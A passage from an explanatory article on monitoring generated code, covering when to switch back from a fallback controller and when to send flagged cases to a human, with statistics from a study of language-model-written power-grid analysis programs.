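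Switching back needs a rule too. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the complex controller resumes once the system is safe and stable. That makes sense if a temporary situation set off the monitor, but a fault in the generated code would still be there, so in that case it may be better to wait to switch back until someone has read the alarm.

### Sending the case to a person

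A person can get information that the monitor lacks, for example by phoning the weather station. *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation* (Wu, Wang and Fan, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on when this is worthwhile for generated code. The researchers had language models write programs for analysing electricity grids. Each program had to produce one number, which they compared with a trusted program's result.

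A matching number did not always mean that the program had done what the user asked. In one case, the user asked for a simplified calculation that treats the grid as if it ran on direct current. The generated code requested this with a setting that the software library silently ignored, so the library ran the full alternating-current calculation instead. The two calculations can give results close enough to match. An estimated 18.5% of the matching outputs from open-weight models came from the wrong analysis.

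They examined 610 programs with matching numbers in detail. Automatic checks reran each program and looked at five things:

- whether it used the right grid and made the requested changes
- whether it used the right calculation method and reached a solution
- whether the power flows and voltages were physically plausible
- whether it took the answer from the right place in the results
- whether the answer really came from the simulation.

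Two power engineers then independently reviewed every program the checks had flagged, and the researchers examined the rest. The table leaves out 38 programs whose tasks were ambiguous or faulty.

| | Wrong analysis | Right analysis |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 129 | 170 |
| **Not flagged** | 14 | 259 |

The checks detected 90.2% of the wrong analyses, but they also flagged 39.6% of the right ones. Only 43.1% of the flagged analyses were actually wrong. Wu and colleagues conclude that the checks can help decide which programs an expert should look at first, but should not approve or reject any program automatically. Automatically rejecting the flagged programs would have discarded 170 correct ones, and automatically approving the rest would have accepted 14 wrong ones.

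Holding a program for an expert does much less harm than rejecting it, because a correct program still reaches the user after a delay. There were only 1.3 false alarms for each real one, so blocking would be worthwhile as soon as a wrong analysis did more than 1.3 times as much harm as a held one. By reviewing 299 of the 572 programs, or about half, experts would find nine-tenths of the wrong ones.

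Wu and colleagues recommend that an expert review every output of analyses that affect grid operation, whether or not the checks flag it. For routine work, they suggest reviewing outputs according to risk or reviewing a sample, once the operator has tested the system locally.

The figures would probably be worse in ordinary use. A quarter of the 572 programs were wrong, which is why so many flags were correct. If only 1 in 100 were wrong, the same checks would produce about 43 false alarms for each correct alarm. Several of the checks also compared the generated program with the trusted one, which would not exist for a new request.

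Reviewers also make mistakes. The two engineers disagreed on 19 of the 332 programs they reviewed, even though they had agreed on rules for deciding. Reviewers can also overlook a real warning among many false ones, as happened with DIDUCE. A reviewer can decide faster and more reliably if the alarm includes the input, the output and the rule the program broke.

A person may also not be available in time. If the monitor fires at 5.50 a.m. and the heating company needs the daily mean at 6, the meteorologist is probably asleep. The script therefore needs a fallback if nobody has replied by the deadline, such as sending yesterday's mean with its date and a note that today's is late.
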